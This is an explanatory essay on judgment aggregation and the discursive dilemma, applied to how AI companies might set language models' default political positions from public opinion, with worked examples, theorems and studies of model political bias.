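# Judgment aggregation and the political positions of AI models

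## What does it mean to set an AI model's political positions from public opinion?

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no opinions on connected questions into one set of answers. Legal scholars first studied the problem in panels of judges, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists later took it up. It now bears on AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These models answer political questions for a very large number of people, and somebody has to decide what the models say. One proposal is to find out what an electorate thinks about taxes, migration or climate policy and train the model to give those views unless a user asks for others.

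A model's *default position* is its answer to a political question when neither the user nor the developer (whoever builds a product on top of the model) has specified a view. If a user asks for a speech against the euro, the speech doesn't show the model's default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Users and developers can change defaults, including the point of view, within safety limits, but they cannot change hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. But a person who never thinks to ask for another view will get the default every time.

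### Where a company can set a default

An AI company can set its model's default positions in three places: the human comparisons used in RLHF, the written constitution, and the rules about when the model should decline to answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kind of answers that people prefer in comparisons. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The company uses these choices to fit a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers, and adjusts it until the scores match those choices. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. If most of the people comparing answers liked those that were friendly to rent control, such answers will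 tend to score higher and the language model will learn to favor them, even though nobody wrote down a view on rent control. The standard method assumes that one true reward function lies behind everybody's choices, so it treats disagreement as noise. Where people really disagree, the company is combining their opinions without having chosen a rule for it, which Conitzer and colleagues consider an opaque or flawed kind of aggregation.

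A constitution is a list of principles, written by people, that a company trains its model to follow. Anthropic publishes one for its model Claude, and OpenAI calls its own document the Model Spec. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state in *Claude's Constitution* that its content directly shapes the model's behaviour. In the original version of constitutional training, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the model first drafts an answer. It is then told to revise the draft to follow one principle from the list, and after several rounds with different principles the last version becomes a training example. In a second stage, another model reads a prompt, some of the principles and two competing answers, and its estimates of which answer is better are used to train a reward model of the kind RLHF uses. A principle can be as broad as a request for balance or as narrow as "support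 a carbon tax", and unlike a reward model, it is written in words that anyone can read.

Rules that tell a model to decline a question work differently, because they leave the model without a position on it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains that the company gathered its reasons for refusing requests into a single part of the Model Spec. KnowTechie reported that Anthropic has used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to tell Claude not to offer "unsolicited political opinions".

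### What positions models take now

For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg had six models write about Swedish politics, in Swedish, before the parliamentary election of September 13, 2026. The team took 97 policy propositions from three popular online questionnaires that match voters with parties, added ten of its own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, including essays, press releases, tweets and letters to the editor. The tasks came from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), a collection built on real users' requests. Each task had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable wording, which makes 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in all. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five grades from "only pro" to "only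 con", with refusals set apart, and the team converted the grades into scores from +2 to −2. When the draft paper came out, two human coders had not yet checked a sample of the grades.

The models refused to answer only 0.9% of the time. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma placed the models somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape.

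A model can appear to be in the political middle without having moderate opinions. The questionnaires coded each party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every issue, never at zero, so a model that wrote balanced text on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the average distances in the study, from 1.45 to 1.92, fall in that range, so they fit a model with no steady opinions as well as one with moderate opinions. ChatGPT's model came close to having no steady opinions, since most of its neutrally prompted texts were balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok and DeepSeek took sides much more often, with a majority of purely supportive texts on 50 and 38 issues respectively.

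No model mostly opposed any proposition under neutral wording, but some of the models' support must come from the wording itself. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is close to asking for an essay in favour. The differences between models are better evidence of their positions because every model got the same prompts. Grok stands out from the others in this comparison.

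| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Sweden should allow the deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Courts should be able to send children to prison | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Sweden should repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Sweden should introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

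The last row matters most because a model that was simply more likely to agree would have scored higher there too, but Grok scored lower. Bruinsma and colleagues found Grok consistently to the right of the other models on migration, crime and gender. But across the 97 issues for which they had every party's position, Grok was about as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates, the prime minister's conservative party.

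A model's default seems to depend a good deal on how one asks for it. The Danish research announced in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) found that all of the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask outright whom to vote for. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that chatbots in Spain mostly avoided recommending a party, and that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. In the Swedish writing tests, however, ChatGPT was the most balanced.

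### Who should decide

How an AI model's political positions are set matters largely because the model may influence its users. Experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, summarised in Nature Asia (2025), suggest that AI models can sway people's political views. The participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so the effect outside the laboratory is less certain.

At present, the company that makes a model usually decides its political positions. OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to its Model Spec, that dozens have written parts of it, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the result. Anthropic has been less explicit, and *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* points out that the constitution leaves open who has to approve amendments. A company may also have an owner with strong views. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, noted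 in the Chalmers University of Technology announcement that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok closer to his own politics, and that more of his values appear in Grok's texts. Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find* notes that almost nothing would stop a company from instructing its chatbot to campaign for the policies it prefers.

The state is another candidate. In July 2025 the Trump administration barred "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality" from the systems the government buys, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. The order applied only to federal purchases, but the government is a very large customer. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that by November Anthropic was advertising its model's even-handedness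 while the administration stepped up its campaign.

Another option is to let each user decide. OpenAI leans this way, arguing that a company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey or disobey according to its own idea of the social good. But a chatbot that adapts to its users may give each one a different account of politics. *AI Pandering (2026)* tests whether ChatGPT and Grok do this. Letting users decide also leaves open what the default should be, since the model needs one before the user has chosen.

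The case for using public opinion is that someone's values will fill that gap, and the people who live with the result have a better claim to choose them than the people who own the servers. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a system that draws on a broad range of people is likely to be fairer and that more people will accept it. They say it is also likely to be more accurate on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something important. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction, with pilot studies of around 1,000 people.

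There are serious objections to setting a model's positions from public opinion. A vote does not make a claim about vaccines or inflation true, and a model that repeated a popular error would be failing its users. A default that 51% of voters support also applies to the other 49% every time they use the chatbot. It is also unclear which public should decide, since the same few models serve Swedes, Danes and Spaniards, who have no common electorate. Conitzer and colleagues consider building several models, one for each country or for each group of like-minded people, but recognize that this could divide people needlessly. A national government may also want one system for all its citizens. These objections are stronger against putting facts to a vote, or holding a single worldwide vote, than against letting a country's voters set the defaults on what that country ought to do.

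A further difficulty with public control is that it requires a rule for combining the opinions of millions of people into one set of positions. Control by an owner doesn't require such a rule, because the opinions come from one person and will be consistent if that person thinks clearly.

### The vocabulary of judgment aggregation

The standard terms, which Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, sets out formally, are easiest to learn on something small. Three flatmates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are thinking of getting a dog. They have three *propositions* before them, a proposition being a statement that a person or a model can accept or reject:

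- The flat is big enough for a dog.
- Somebody is at home during the day.
- We should get a dog.

They agree in advance that they should get a dog if the first two are true, and otherwise not.

The *agenda* is the list of propositions to be decided, together with their negations, such as "the flat is not big enough". Here it has six entries. A *judgment set* is the set of all propositions on the agenda that one person, or the group, accepts. It is *complete* if it contains either each proposition or its negation. Ben's would be incomplete if he had a view about the flat and the dog but none about who is at home. A judgment set is *consistent* if all its propositions can be true together, in this case under the flatmates' agreement. "Big enough, somebody at home, no dog" is complete but inconsistent. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight complete judgment sets, and the agreement rules out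 four of them.

The most obvious way to get from three judgment sets to one is *issue-by-issue majority*, under which the group accepts a proposition *p* exactly when more than half of the voters do, or *N*(*p*) > *n*/2, where *n* is the number of voters and *N*(*p*) is the number who accept *p*. Suppose Ana and Ben accept all three propositions, while Chloe accepts that the flat is big enough but thinks nobody is at home, and so is against the dog. All three voters accept that the flat is big enough, and two of the three accept each of the other propositions. The group therefore accepts all three propositions, and its judgment set is complete and consistent. (With an even number of voters, a tie could leave it incomplete.) The rule counts each proposition separately, without using the agreement that connects the dog to the other two questions.

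### Why a model's positions have to fit together

Political questions are connected in the same way, though less strictly. The Swedish list includes proposals to invest more in defence, to lower taxes, and to pay for a larger defence with higher taxes. Someone can consistently support the first two and reject the third, because the money could come from borrowing or from cuts elsewhere. But if they also reject borrowing and cuts, they have no way to pay for the extra defence spending.

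A voter can hold inconsistent positions without ever noticing, because nobody asks people to explain themselves at the ballot box. A parliament votes on one bill at a time, and its members often have different reasons for their votes. But a user can ask a chatbot about defence, taxes and borrowing in one sitting, and ask for its reasons after each answer. Suppose the model's default answers in the dog example were that the flat is big enough, that somebody is home during the day, and that the household should not get a dog. A user who asked only for the verdict would hear no, while a user who asked only about the flat and the daytime would conclude yes. The model could not honestly explain its answers to either of them, because its own reasons support getting the dog.

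Contradictory political positions matter more in a model than in a single voter, because the voter casts one vote while the model repeats the contradiction in every conversation that touches the subject. Röttger and colleagues note that millions of people already use models to help them write about political and other issues. Two of these people could get opposite advice from the same model, each believing it to be the model's settled view.

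Models already take positions that fit together poorly in this way, without any public vote. In the Bruinsma and colleagues data, the five models other than Grok wrote, on average, in favour of both a third legal gender and repeal of the Gender Recognition Act. Parliament could do both by replacing the Act with another law, so the positions don't strictly contradict each other. But the combination is odd, and the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats, who want the repeal, oppose the third gender. The most likely explanation comes from the neutral prompts, where models asked to write about a proposal tended to write in favour of it, whatever its political direction.

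Default positions are meant to settle what a model answers, and contradictory defaults fail to do this on the questions where they conflict. Inconsistency would be defensible if the aim were only to portray the public, since people often hold inconsistent opinions and manage well enough. Conitzer and colleagues raise inconsistency as a concern about their own proposal, because naive ways of combining many people's judgments can produce logically inconsistent conclusions.

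## How can voters with consistent views produce contradictory positions?

Suppose a company takes its model's default positions on petrol cars from the voters of one city, by issue-by-issue majority. It asks them about three propositions:

- *p*: Petrol cars in the city centre do serious harm to health.
- *r*: Serious harm to health is enough reason to ban them there.
- *q*: The city should ban them there.

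All the voters agree that *q* holds exactly when *p* and *r* both hold. They fall into three blocs.

| | Share of voters | *p*: serious harm | *r*: enough reason | *q*: ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | 45% | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | 35% | No | Yes | No |
| Support | | 65% | 55% | 20% |
| Majority position | | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc in the table has consistent views. Bloc B thinks the fumes do serious harm but people should be free to drive anyway. Bloc C would ban cars that did serious harm, but thinks these don't. The majority positions in the last row are still inconsistent, because anyone who accepts both reasons has to accept the ban, and the majority rejects it.

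If the model is given those positions and three users each ask about one proposition, it will tell the first that the cars do serious harm, the second that serious harm is enough reason for a ban, and the third that the city should not ban the cars. As in the dog example, nobody who asks only one question can notice the contradiction.

A fourth user asks why the city should not ban the cars. The model could answer that the harm isn't serious (bloc C's reason) or that serious harm isn't enough to justify a ban (bloc B's), but its own default positions reject both. Any other reason, such as the cost of enforcement, would be made up, since no voter gave it. The model could truthfully report that 80% of voters oppose the ban and disagree about why, but that wouldn't explain why the city should leave the cars alone.

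*Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit 2001) calls a group in this condition "unconversable", meaning that nobody can take its stated reasons at face value or use them to criticise its later decisions. Pettit imagines a single person made up of three selves who vote on whether to buy a Volvo. The economic self wants a car but finds Volvos too expensive, the ecological self wants no car but thinks a Volvo is the best of them, and the social self wants a car and wants a Volvo. If the vote on the purchase settles the matter, this person refuses to buy a Volvo while holding, by majority, that a car is desirable and that a Volvo is the best one to get. Pettit meant this as an analogy for groups, but it also describes the model in the car-ban example fairly well, because that model is a single speaker that answers with the votes of several voters.

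### Why the majorities contradict each other

The majority for *p* consists of blocs A and B, and the majority for *r* consists of blocs A and C. Only bloc A, a fifth of the electorate, belongs to both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, say the general cause of such contradictions is that each reason has majority support but only a minority accepts all the reasons. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

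How large the contradictory majorities can be depends on the size of what *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) calls a *minimal inconsistent set*, a contradictory set of propositions that becomes consistent when any one member is removed. Given the voters' agreement about the ban, {*p*, *r*, not-*q*} is one of these. Any two of its members are consistent with each other, since each of the three blocs accepts a different pair.

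Take a minimal inconsistent set of *k* propositions. A consistent voter cannot accept all of them and so accepts at most *k* − 1. If *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ are the shares of voters who accept each proposition, then

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ ≤ *k* − 1,

and the average share is at most (*k* − 1)/*k*. All the propositions can reach that figure at once if the voters split into *k* equal groups and each group rejects a different one. In the car-ban example every voter accepts exactly two of the three, so the shares add up to 200%: 65% for *p*, 55% for *r* and 80% for not-*q*.

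For *k* = 3, the limit is two thirds. Three equal blocs with the same opinions as A, B and C would produce majorities of 66.7% for each reason and against the ban.

For *k* = 10 the limit is 90%. Suppose ten equal groups of voters all agree that a policy should be accepted if nine conditions hold. One group thinks all nine hold and supports the policy. Each of the other nine groups doubts a different condition and opposes it. Every condition then has 90% support, but 90% of voters reject the policy that follows from them. A company that looked at these results one at a time would see ten overwhelming majorities and probably feel safe adopting all ten positions.

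With *k* = 2 the limit is one half, so two propositions that contradict each other can never both have a majority. Dietrich and List prove that issue-by-issue majority voting guarantees consistency only when no minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members. (Groups of two or four voters are exceptions, which hardly matters for an electorate.) More generally, a group that accepts propositions by a fixed threshold can guarantee consistency only if it requires support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters, where *k* is the size of the largest such set. This bound describes the worst case, and how often real voters divide in this way is an empirical question.

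The contradiction can arise even if voters disagree about which reasons settle the matter, as Pettit grants a large electorate usually will. They need to agree only that *p* and *r* together are enough for *q*, which is hard to deny for anyone who accepts that serious harm is "enough reason". They need not agree that nothing else would justify a ban. Some people, for example, would ban petrol cars because of the noise, whatever the fumes do. If half of bloc C wanted the ban for that reason, 62.5% of voters would still oppose it, and the majorities for *p* and *r* would stay the same. But if enough voters supported the ban for other reasons, the contradiction would disappear.

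### From the courts to a general theory

Lawyers came across the problem in courts with several judges. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) describes a criminal appeal on the grounds that the police forced a confession and that the court chose the jury improperly. Either ground would be enough to overturn the conviction. One judge accepts only the first, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes on each ground separately, both fail by two votes to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager found this outcome "paradoxical" and unfair to the defendant, but also saw a case for voting on each ground, because it helps a court treat similar cases alike.

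The car ban needs both reasons, but in the appeal either reason is enough, so the contradiction runs in the opposite direction. Most of the judges support a reversal, but neither reason for it has a majority. A model could likewise recommend a policy that some voters want for the climate and others for jobs, while rejecting every argument for it.

Later writers usually repeat the version about a contract dispute, which List and Pettit take from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points and the other two each accept a different one, so the votes have the same pattern as in the car-ban example. Kornhauser and Sager suggested that judges in such cases hold a "metavote" on whether to vote on the points or on the verdict. They named the problem the *doctrinal paradox*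 because legal doctrine sets which points decide the case.

Pettit saw that the same problem can arise outside the law, in any group that makes judgments on the basis of reasons, including a workplace, a church or a political party. He renamed it the *discursive dilemma*, preferring "dilemma" because the group faces a choice between two undesirable options, which is not strictly a paradox. It can follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its positions consistent and overrule a majority on some question.

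List and Pettit then modeled the problem formally. Each person has a judgment set that is complete, consistent and *deductively closed*, which means that it includes everything on the agenda that follows from the judgments in it. An aggregation method combines these sets into one for the group. They proved that the problem affects not just majority voting but every method that meets a few modest conditions.

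Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, credits Pettit with a small but important step. Lawyers had worried about two ways of voting that gave different verdicts. Pettit shifted attention to contradictions among all the propositions a group accepts, which removed the distinction between reasons and conclusions. Mongin doubts that this simplification suits the law, where the distinction matters. It suits a chatbot better, because users can ask about the ban before the fumes, or never ask about the fumes.

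Some of these contradictions are harmless. In Kornhauser and Sager (2004), *The Many as One*, three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Two think that the quality of the food should decide, and two think that the ribs are better, yet two want the bistro, one of them because it is close. This has the same form as the car-ban case, but the friends should go to the bistro, since they only want to satisfy as many of the group as possible. Kornhauser and Sager would treat many public spending decisions in the same way. Questions with a factual premise are different, because people who disagree about the premise cannot all be correct. Kornhauser and Sager's example is a plan for drastic cuts in car emissions, which everyone agrees would be right if a prediction about global warming were true. The car ban also has a factual premise, *p*, so a model that contradicts itself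 about the ban is also giving somebody bad information.

### The same problem with numbers

Many political questions are about how much rather than whether. For these, the natural counterpart of a majority vote is the *median*, the middle answer when the answers are put in order, because no majority favors a higher or lower one. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that medians can also contradict each other, as can averages. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity (output per worker), employment and GDP, and all accept that GDP is productivity multiplied by employment.

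| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's productivity and employment figures multiply to give that expert's GDP figure, but the medians are inconsistent, since 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion and the median GDP is 2,900 billion. Expert 3 is in the middle on productivity and employment, but expert 1 is in the middle on GDP, so the medians mix two people's views. The averages are also inconsistent. Multiplying average productivity by average employment gives a GDP of 103 thousand times 30 million, or 3,090 billion, which is about 74 billion more than the average GDP estimate because the experts with higher productivity figures have lower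 employment figures.

Dietrich and List mention that the inputs of several AI agents may also need to be combined. They do not discuss the political positions of a single model, but a model that took its economic figures from a panel or a survey, one figure at a time, would have the same problem.

*Collective economic decisions and the discursive dilemma* (Claussen and Røisland, 2005) proves that when quantities are linked only by addition and subtraction, their averages are always consistent with each other, but their medians can conflict as soon as a conclusion depends on two or more quantities. *The discursive dilemma in monetary policy* (Claussen and Røisland, 2010) gives the example of a nine-member committee that sets interest rates by an agreed formula. Putting the median view of each input into the formula gives a rate of 4%, but a direct vote on the rate gives 4.5%.

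### Taxes, spending and deficits

A government's deficit is its spending minus its revenue, so if each voter's targets for the three are consistent, the average targets will be too, but the median targets may not be. Suppose three equally large blocs of voters give the following targets, as percentages of GDP.

| | Spending | Revenue | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Second bloc | 45 | 40 | 5 |
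| Third bloc | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Median | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 43.3 | 1.7 |

A model that adopted the medians would tell users that the state should spend 45% of GDP, collect 40% and borrow nothing, which is impossible. The averages are consistent, since spending 45% and collecting 43.3% leaves a deficit of 1.7%. But no bloc wants that deficit, and two thirds of the voters want none. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because a voter can pull the result by naming an extreme figure. And averages aren't always consistent in other parts of tax policy. Income tax revenue is the rate multiplied by taxable income, so a model with average views on all three could contradict itself as the panel of experts did.

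If the company asks yes-or-no questions instead, the (*k* − 1)/*k* bound applies. These five propositions cannot all be true, but any four of them can: the state should collect less in tax, it should spend more on defence, it should not cut anything else, it should not borrow more, and growth will not make up the difference. Without the one about defence, for example, cuts to defence could pay for the lower taxes. With *k* = 5, each of the five could have the support of 80% of voters.

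The questions don't have to come in the same survey. List and Pettit imagine a party that decides each of its promises by majority vote. In January it promises to reduce taxes, and in June it promises to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier promises limit what it can consistently say. A company that added new default positions to its model every few months would be in the same situation.

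## How often would this happen with a real electorate?

Consistent voters can produce contradictory majorities, but they often don't. Whether they do depends on which combinations of opinions they hold. Political opinions tend to be correlated. Someone who wants higher taxes on the rich, for example, is more likely than average to want a higher minimum wage. If the correlations are strong enough, taking the majority view on each issue won't produce a contradiction.

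### Lining the voters up

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, states this idea precisely as a condition called *unidimensional alignment*. Voters meet it if they can stand in a line such that, for every proposition on the agenda, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The dividing point can differ between propositions, but the order of the voters must stay the same. List has in mind a line from most liberal to most conservative. Everyone to the left of some point might favour a free-trade measure, for example, and everyone to the right might oppose it.

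Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, stand in such a line. The middle voter has (*n* − 1)/2 people on each side. If this voter accepts a proposition, everybody on at least one side accepts it too, so at least (*n* + 1)/2 voters, a majority, accept it. If the middle voter rejects it, a majority rejects it for the same reason. The majority therefore agrees with the middle voter on every proposition, and the group's judgment set is consistent because it is the same as that voter's. With an even number of voters, the group accepts whatever the two middle voters both accept, and only tied questions remain undecided.

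The three blocs in the car-ban example cannot line up, because each would have to stand at an end and a line has only two. A bloc has to stand at an end when it is alone in its view on a question. Bloc A is alone in wanting the ban, bloc B is alone in denying that serious harm is enough reason for a ban, and bloc C is alone in denying that the cars do serious harm.

Changing one opinion would fix this. If bloc C also thought that serious harm was not enough reason for a ban, the blocs could stand in the order A, B, C. The middle voter would belong to bloc B, and the majority would share bloc B's views that there is serious harm, that it is not enough reason for a ban, and that there should be no ban.

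Strict alignment is a demanding condition for an electorate. Each proposition divides the line at one point, so *m* propositions allow at most *m* + 1 different judgment sets. On the 107 issues in the Swedish study of AI models, the whole country could hold at most 108 different sets. But List points out that the condition is sufficient for consistency and not necessary, and small departures from it may do little damage. Suppose that bloc C were only 3% of the city and blocs A and B were both larger. A majority would accept that harm is "enough reason" only if blocs A and C together passed 50%, so the contradiction could arise only if support for the ban itself lay between 47% and 50%.

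List also shows that majority positions are still consistent when voters line up in a different order on each unconnected group of issues, such as cars and criminal justice. This helps less with public spending, because a budget connects almost everything the state does.

### The probability of a contradiction

In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated how likely the paradox is when two reasons are jointly necessary and sufficient for a conclusion, as in the car ban. In the model, every voter has the same probabilities of accepting both reasons, only the first, only the second, or neither, and voters decide independently. The first four columns below give these probabilities, and the last three give the chance of contradictory majorities.

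| Both reasons | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,501 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 9.8% | 33.6% | 61.0% |
| 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 9.7% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 11.8% | 58.0% | 78.1% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12.2% | 42.0% | 21.9% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 21.6% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

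In a small group, chance has a large effect on the result. As the group grows, the actual shares get closer to the expected ones, and the probability of a contradiction approaches 0 or 1. It approaches 1 if a majority is expected to accept each reason but not the conclusion. It approaches 0 if less than half the group is expected to accept at least one of the reasons, or if more than half is expected to accept the conclusion. The outcome stays uncertain in a large group only if an expected share is exactly one half, as in the top row.

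For an electorate of millions, the contradiction is practically certain or practically impossible, depending on how opinion divides. A survey of 1,001 people drawn at random from the car-ban city would reproduce the contradiction about 99.9% of the time. It is not a sampling error, so a bigger sample wouldn't remove it.

It is harder to say how common such divisions are. A crude estimate treats every possible split of the electorate among the four judgment sets as equally likely. If *a* is the share of voters who accept both reasons, the density of splits at *a* is 3(1 − *a*)², and for *a* below one half, a fraction (*a*/(1 − *a*))² of them produce the paradox. The overall proportion is the integral of 3*a*² from 0 to ½, which is one eighth. Real splits are not all equally likely, but the result suggests that the paradox does not require a very unusual division of opinion.

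Adding reasons can make a contradiction more likely. If a share *s* of voters accepts each of *k* reasons, and each voter's opinions on the reasons are independent, then *s*ᵏ of voters accept them all. With two reasons, the conclusion loses its majority when *s* falls below 70.7%. This threshold rises to 79.4% with three reasons, 87.1% with five and 93.3% with ten. List treats *s* as the chance that a voter judges a true reason correctly. If voters' accuracy on each reason is above 50% but below the threshold, a large electorate will almost certainly contradict itself when all the reasons are true. If one of the reasons is false, a majority will reject it and there is no contradiction.

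List's numbers depend heavily on the assumption that opinions on different reasons are unrelated, as List acknowledges. If three reasons each have 75% support and opinions on them are unrelated, 42% of people accept all three and therefore the conclusion. If the same 75% accepted every reason, the conclusion would have 75% support, and if the doubters of each reason were all different people, it would have only 25%. Real opinions on related questions are usually correlated, which also brings voters closer to standing in a line. List's numbers are therefore probably too pessimistic for issues that divide people along party lines, and more realistic for issues that cut across them.

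Liu and Xia (2022), in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes*, dropped the assumption that all voters have the same probabilities. They let an imaginary adversary choose each voter's distribution of opinions from a permitted set, then drew each voter's opinions independently from that distribution. Their theorem covers any number of reasons, any logical rule that connects them to one conclusion, and any fixed threshold for accepting a proposition. If a contradiction is possible, its probability either shrinks as the electorate grows or stays above some positive level. In one of their examples, between 64% and 70% of voters are expected to accept both reasons, and the risk shrinks exponentially. In another, the adversary can choose between an equal split among accepting both reasons, only the first, only the second and neither, and a split of 32%, 32%, 32% and 4%. The risk then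 stays above some positive level however large the electorate is.

List's *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005) concludes that the paradox is likely under plausible conditions. That conclusion depends on which conditions count as plausible, and mathematics can't settle that. Liu and Xia write that there is too little data to know how often the paradox occurs in reality, because the classic cases come from courts and other bodies that decide rarely and in private.

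### Ballots and bills

Referendums provide some data. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) studies votes on several propositions at once. Its best material comes from California in November 1990, when the ballot had 28 statewide propositions on subjects from child care to term limits. Images of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County showed how each person voted on every proposition. Eleven propositions passed in the county, but no voter had chosen the winning combination of 11 yeses and 17 noes.

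This is not very surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, and nearly all of them were bound to have no supporters. It also isn't a contradiction, since the measures are unconnected and a county can consistently pass any 11 of them. The ballots are more useful as a test of whether voters are aligned. Strict alignment on 28 propositions allows 29 different ballots, or 57 if abstentions count as a third answer. In Los Angeles, the most common ballot was blank and made up 1.75% of the total, "all no" made up 1.72%, and the ninth most common made up only 0.20%. The 57 most common ballots therefore covered less than a fifth of the voters. Some of this variety surely comes from fatigue and guesswork, since few people have a settled view on 28 measures, but a survey used to set a model's default positions would have the same problem.

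Three of the propositions were environmental bond issues. The voters passed two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of them had chosen, while 26% voted for all three and 25% against all three. Brams and colleagues regard the result as incoherent because it favours the environment twice and opposes it once. But a rare combination can win even when voters line up perfectly, if most are near the two ends and few are in the middle. The winner's rank does count against alignment here. It was the fifth most common of the eight combinations, and voters who line up perfectly can choose at most four combinations on three propositions. List adds that the result would become a real contradiction if the county also voted on the winning combination as a whole, since at least 94% of voters had disagreed with some part of it.

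Brams and colleagues found a similar pattern in Congress. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget and, three months later, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Only 18% of members voted for both, while 32% voted for the budget alone, 36% for NAFTA alone and 14% for neither. A model with that House as its electorate would support the budget, support NAFTA, and oppose having both. No Republicans and 84% of Democrats voted for the budget, while 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats voted for NAFTA. A contradiction is most likely when, as here, the issues split the electorate in different ways.

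Brams and colleagues cite an older example about taxes. In a 1971 study of the Revenue Act of 1932, Blydenburgh reconstructed what House members wanted and concluded that majorities preferred one version of the Act to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Such a circle is known as *Condorcet's paradox*, a contradiction among majority judgments of the form "this is better than that". The evidence is indirect, because the House never voted on all three pairs. List thinks such circles are rare in large electorates and expects contradictions between reasons and conclusions to be more common.

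### Voters who contradict themselves

All these calculations assume that each voter's answers are consistent. Real respondents' answers may not be, and published polls often give only the total for each question, which may not show whether a contradiction came from individual voters or from combining their answers.

Take three positions that cannot all hold: the state should collect less tax, it should spend more, and it should not borrow more. Suppose a poll found 60% support for the first, 65% for the second and 70% for the third. These add up to 195%, within the 200% limit for consistent voters, so it is possible that nobody in the poll contradicted themselves. It is equally possible that 60% of them did. Now suppose the figures were 70%, 75% and 80%, or 225% in all. At least 25% of respondents must then have accepted all three. In general, if shares *s*₁ to *s*ₖ accept the members of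 a contradictory set, the share who accept every member is at least

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ − (*k* − 1).

To get beyond this minimum, a company would need each respondent's answers to all the connected questions, as Brams and colleagues had for Los Angeles. A survey that saves time by asking different people different questions doesn't collect this information.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company can go back to a respondent who wants lower taxes, higher spending and no new debt, point out the conflict, and ask which of the three they would give up. The answer is better evidence of what that person wants than any formula applied to the original three. Going back to the car-ban blocs would achieve nothing, since none of them has made a mistake. Counting on errors to cancel out would not help either. List notes that collective contradictions are less likely when the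 model leaves out inconsistent voters, so including them would strengthen the case for concern.

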